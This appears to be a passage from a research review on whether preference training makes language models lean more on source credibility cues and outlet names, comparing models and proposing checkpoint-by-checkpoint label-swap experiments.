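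In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) report that the later training they examined also increased models' reliance on signs of credibility without teaching them to check the numbers. They gave six models workplace discussions in which four sources disagreed about a number. A lone dissenting source had much more influence when it described a plausible method and gave statistics, even impossible ones. On a scale from 0 (following the other sources) to 1 (following the lone source), Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones, though it could identify some of the same errors when it saw the claim by itself. The study varied how a source presented its work rather than its name.

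### Two tunings of one base model

Khan and colleagues' comparison of two Llama models provides the most direct evidence on news outlets. Outlet names affected Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's choices between articles much more than DeepSeek-Llama's, but the two models differed far less when they ranked the outlets by name. DeepSeek-Llama still distinguished between outlets, but this hardly affected which articles it chose.

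This comparison doesn't show that preference training was responsible. DeepSeek trained its version on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, so the two models also differ in their instruction data and in how they reason before answering. Position bias may also have hidden some of DeepSeek-Llama's preferences.

Another pair of models built on the same base model differs much less. In Song and colleagues' search tests, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's preference scores for the 12 most frequent sites differed from those of the final version of Tulu-3-8B by 2.8 points on average, and the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.97. Meta and the developers of Tulu used different data for the later training, so the similarity may come from the shared base.

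But the correlation between Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B, which has a different base model from another company, is also 0.97. Agreement about which sites are better is therefore weak evidence that the shared base matters. The sizes of the scores are slightly better evidence, since Qwen's differ from Llama's by 5.0 points on average. But that difference could be because the two Llama-based models are the same size and much smaller than Qwen.

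### The same label swap at every stage

Running the same label swap on an open model before and after each stage of training could separate these causes. Tulu-3 and OLMo-2 are suitable because their developers have released the base model and the checkpoints that followed instruction tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Nobody seems to have published such a test with outlet names or web domains. The closest experiment, by Yao and colleagues, used professors and strangers instead of outlets.

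The experimenter would give each checkpoint the same pairs of articles, with every combination of outlet name and position, and again with no names. The prompts would need to be plain text ending in "Answer:" so that the base model could respond. A second run in chat format would show whether the format matters. The experimenter would record the probability of each answer as well as the choice, to detect preferences too weak to change the choice and to avoid concluding that a model had lost its preference when it had only become more confident in its answers.

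Studies should report how a model ranks the outlets separately from how strong its preference is. Suppose that all the checkpoints rank the outlets alike, and that swapping a favoured name for an unfavoured one changes the log-odds by 0.5 in the base model, 0.6 after instruction tuning and 1.5 after DPO. Pretraining would then explain the ranking, and DPO would explain most of the strength. If the ranking changed after DPO, preference training would be doing more than strengthening an existing preference.

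A jump in the source-label effect after DPO wouldn't show which part of the preference data caused it. An experimenter could test whether the source names were responsible by repeating DPO from the same instruction-tuned checkpoint, once with the original data and once with the names masked. If masking removed the jump, the model had learned it from the names in the data. If the jump remained, the model had probably learned a more general standard for good answers and applied it to outlets it already knew.
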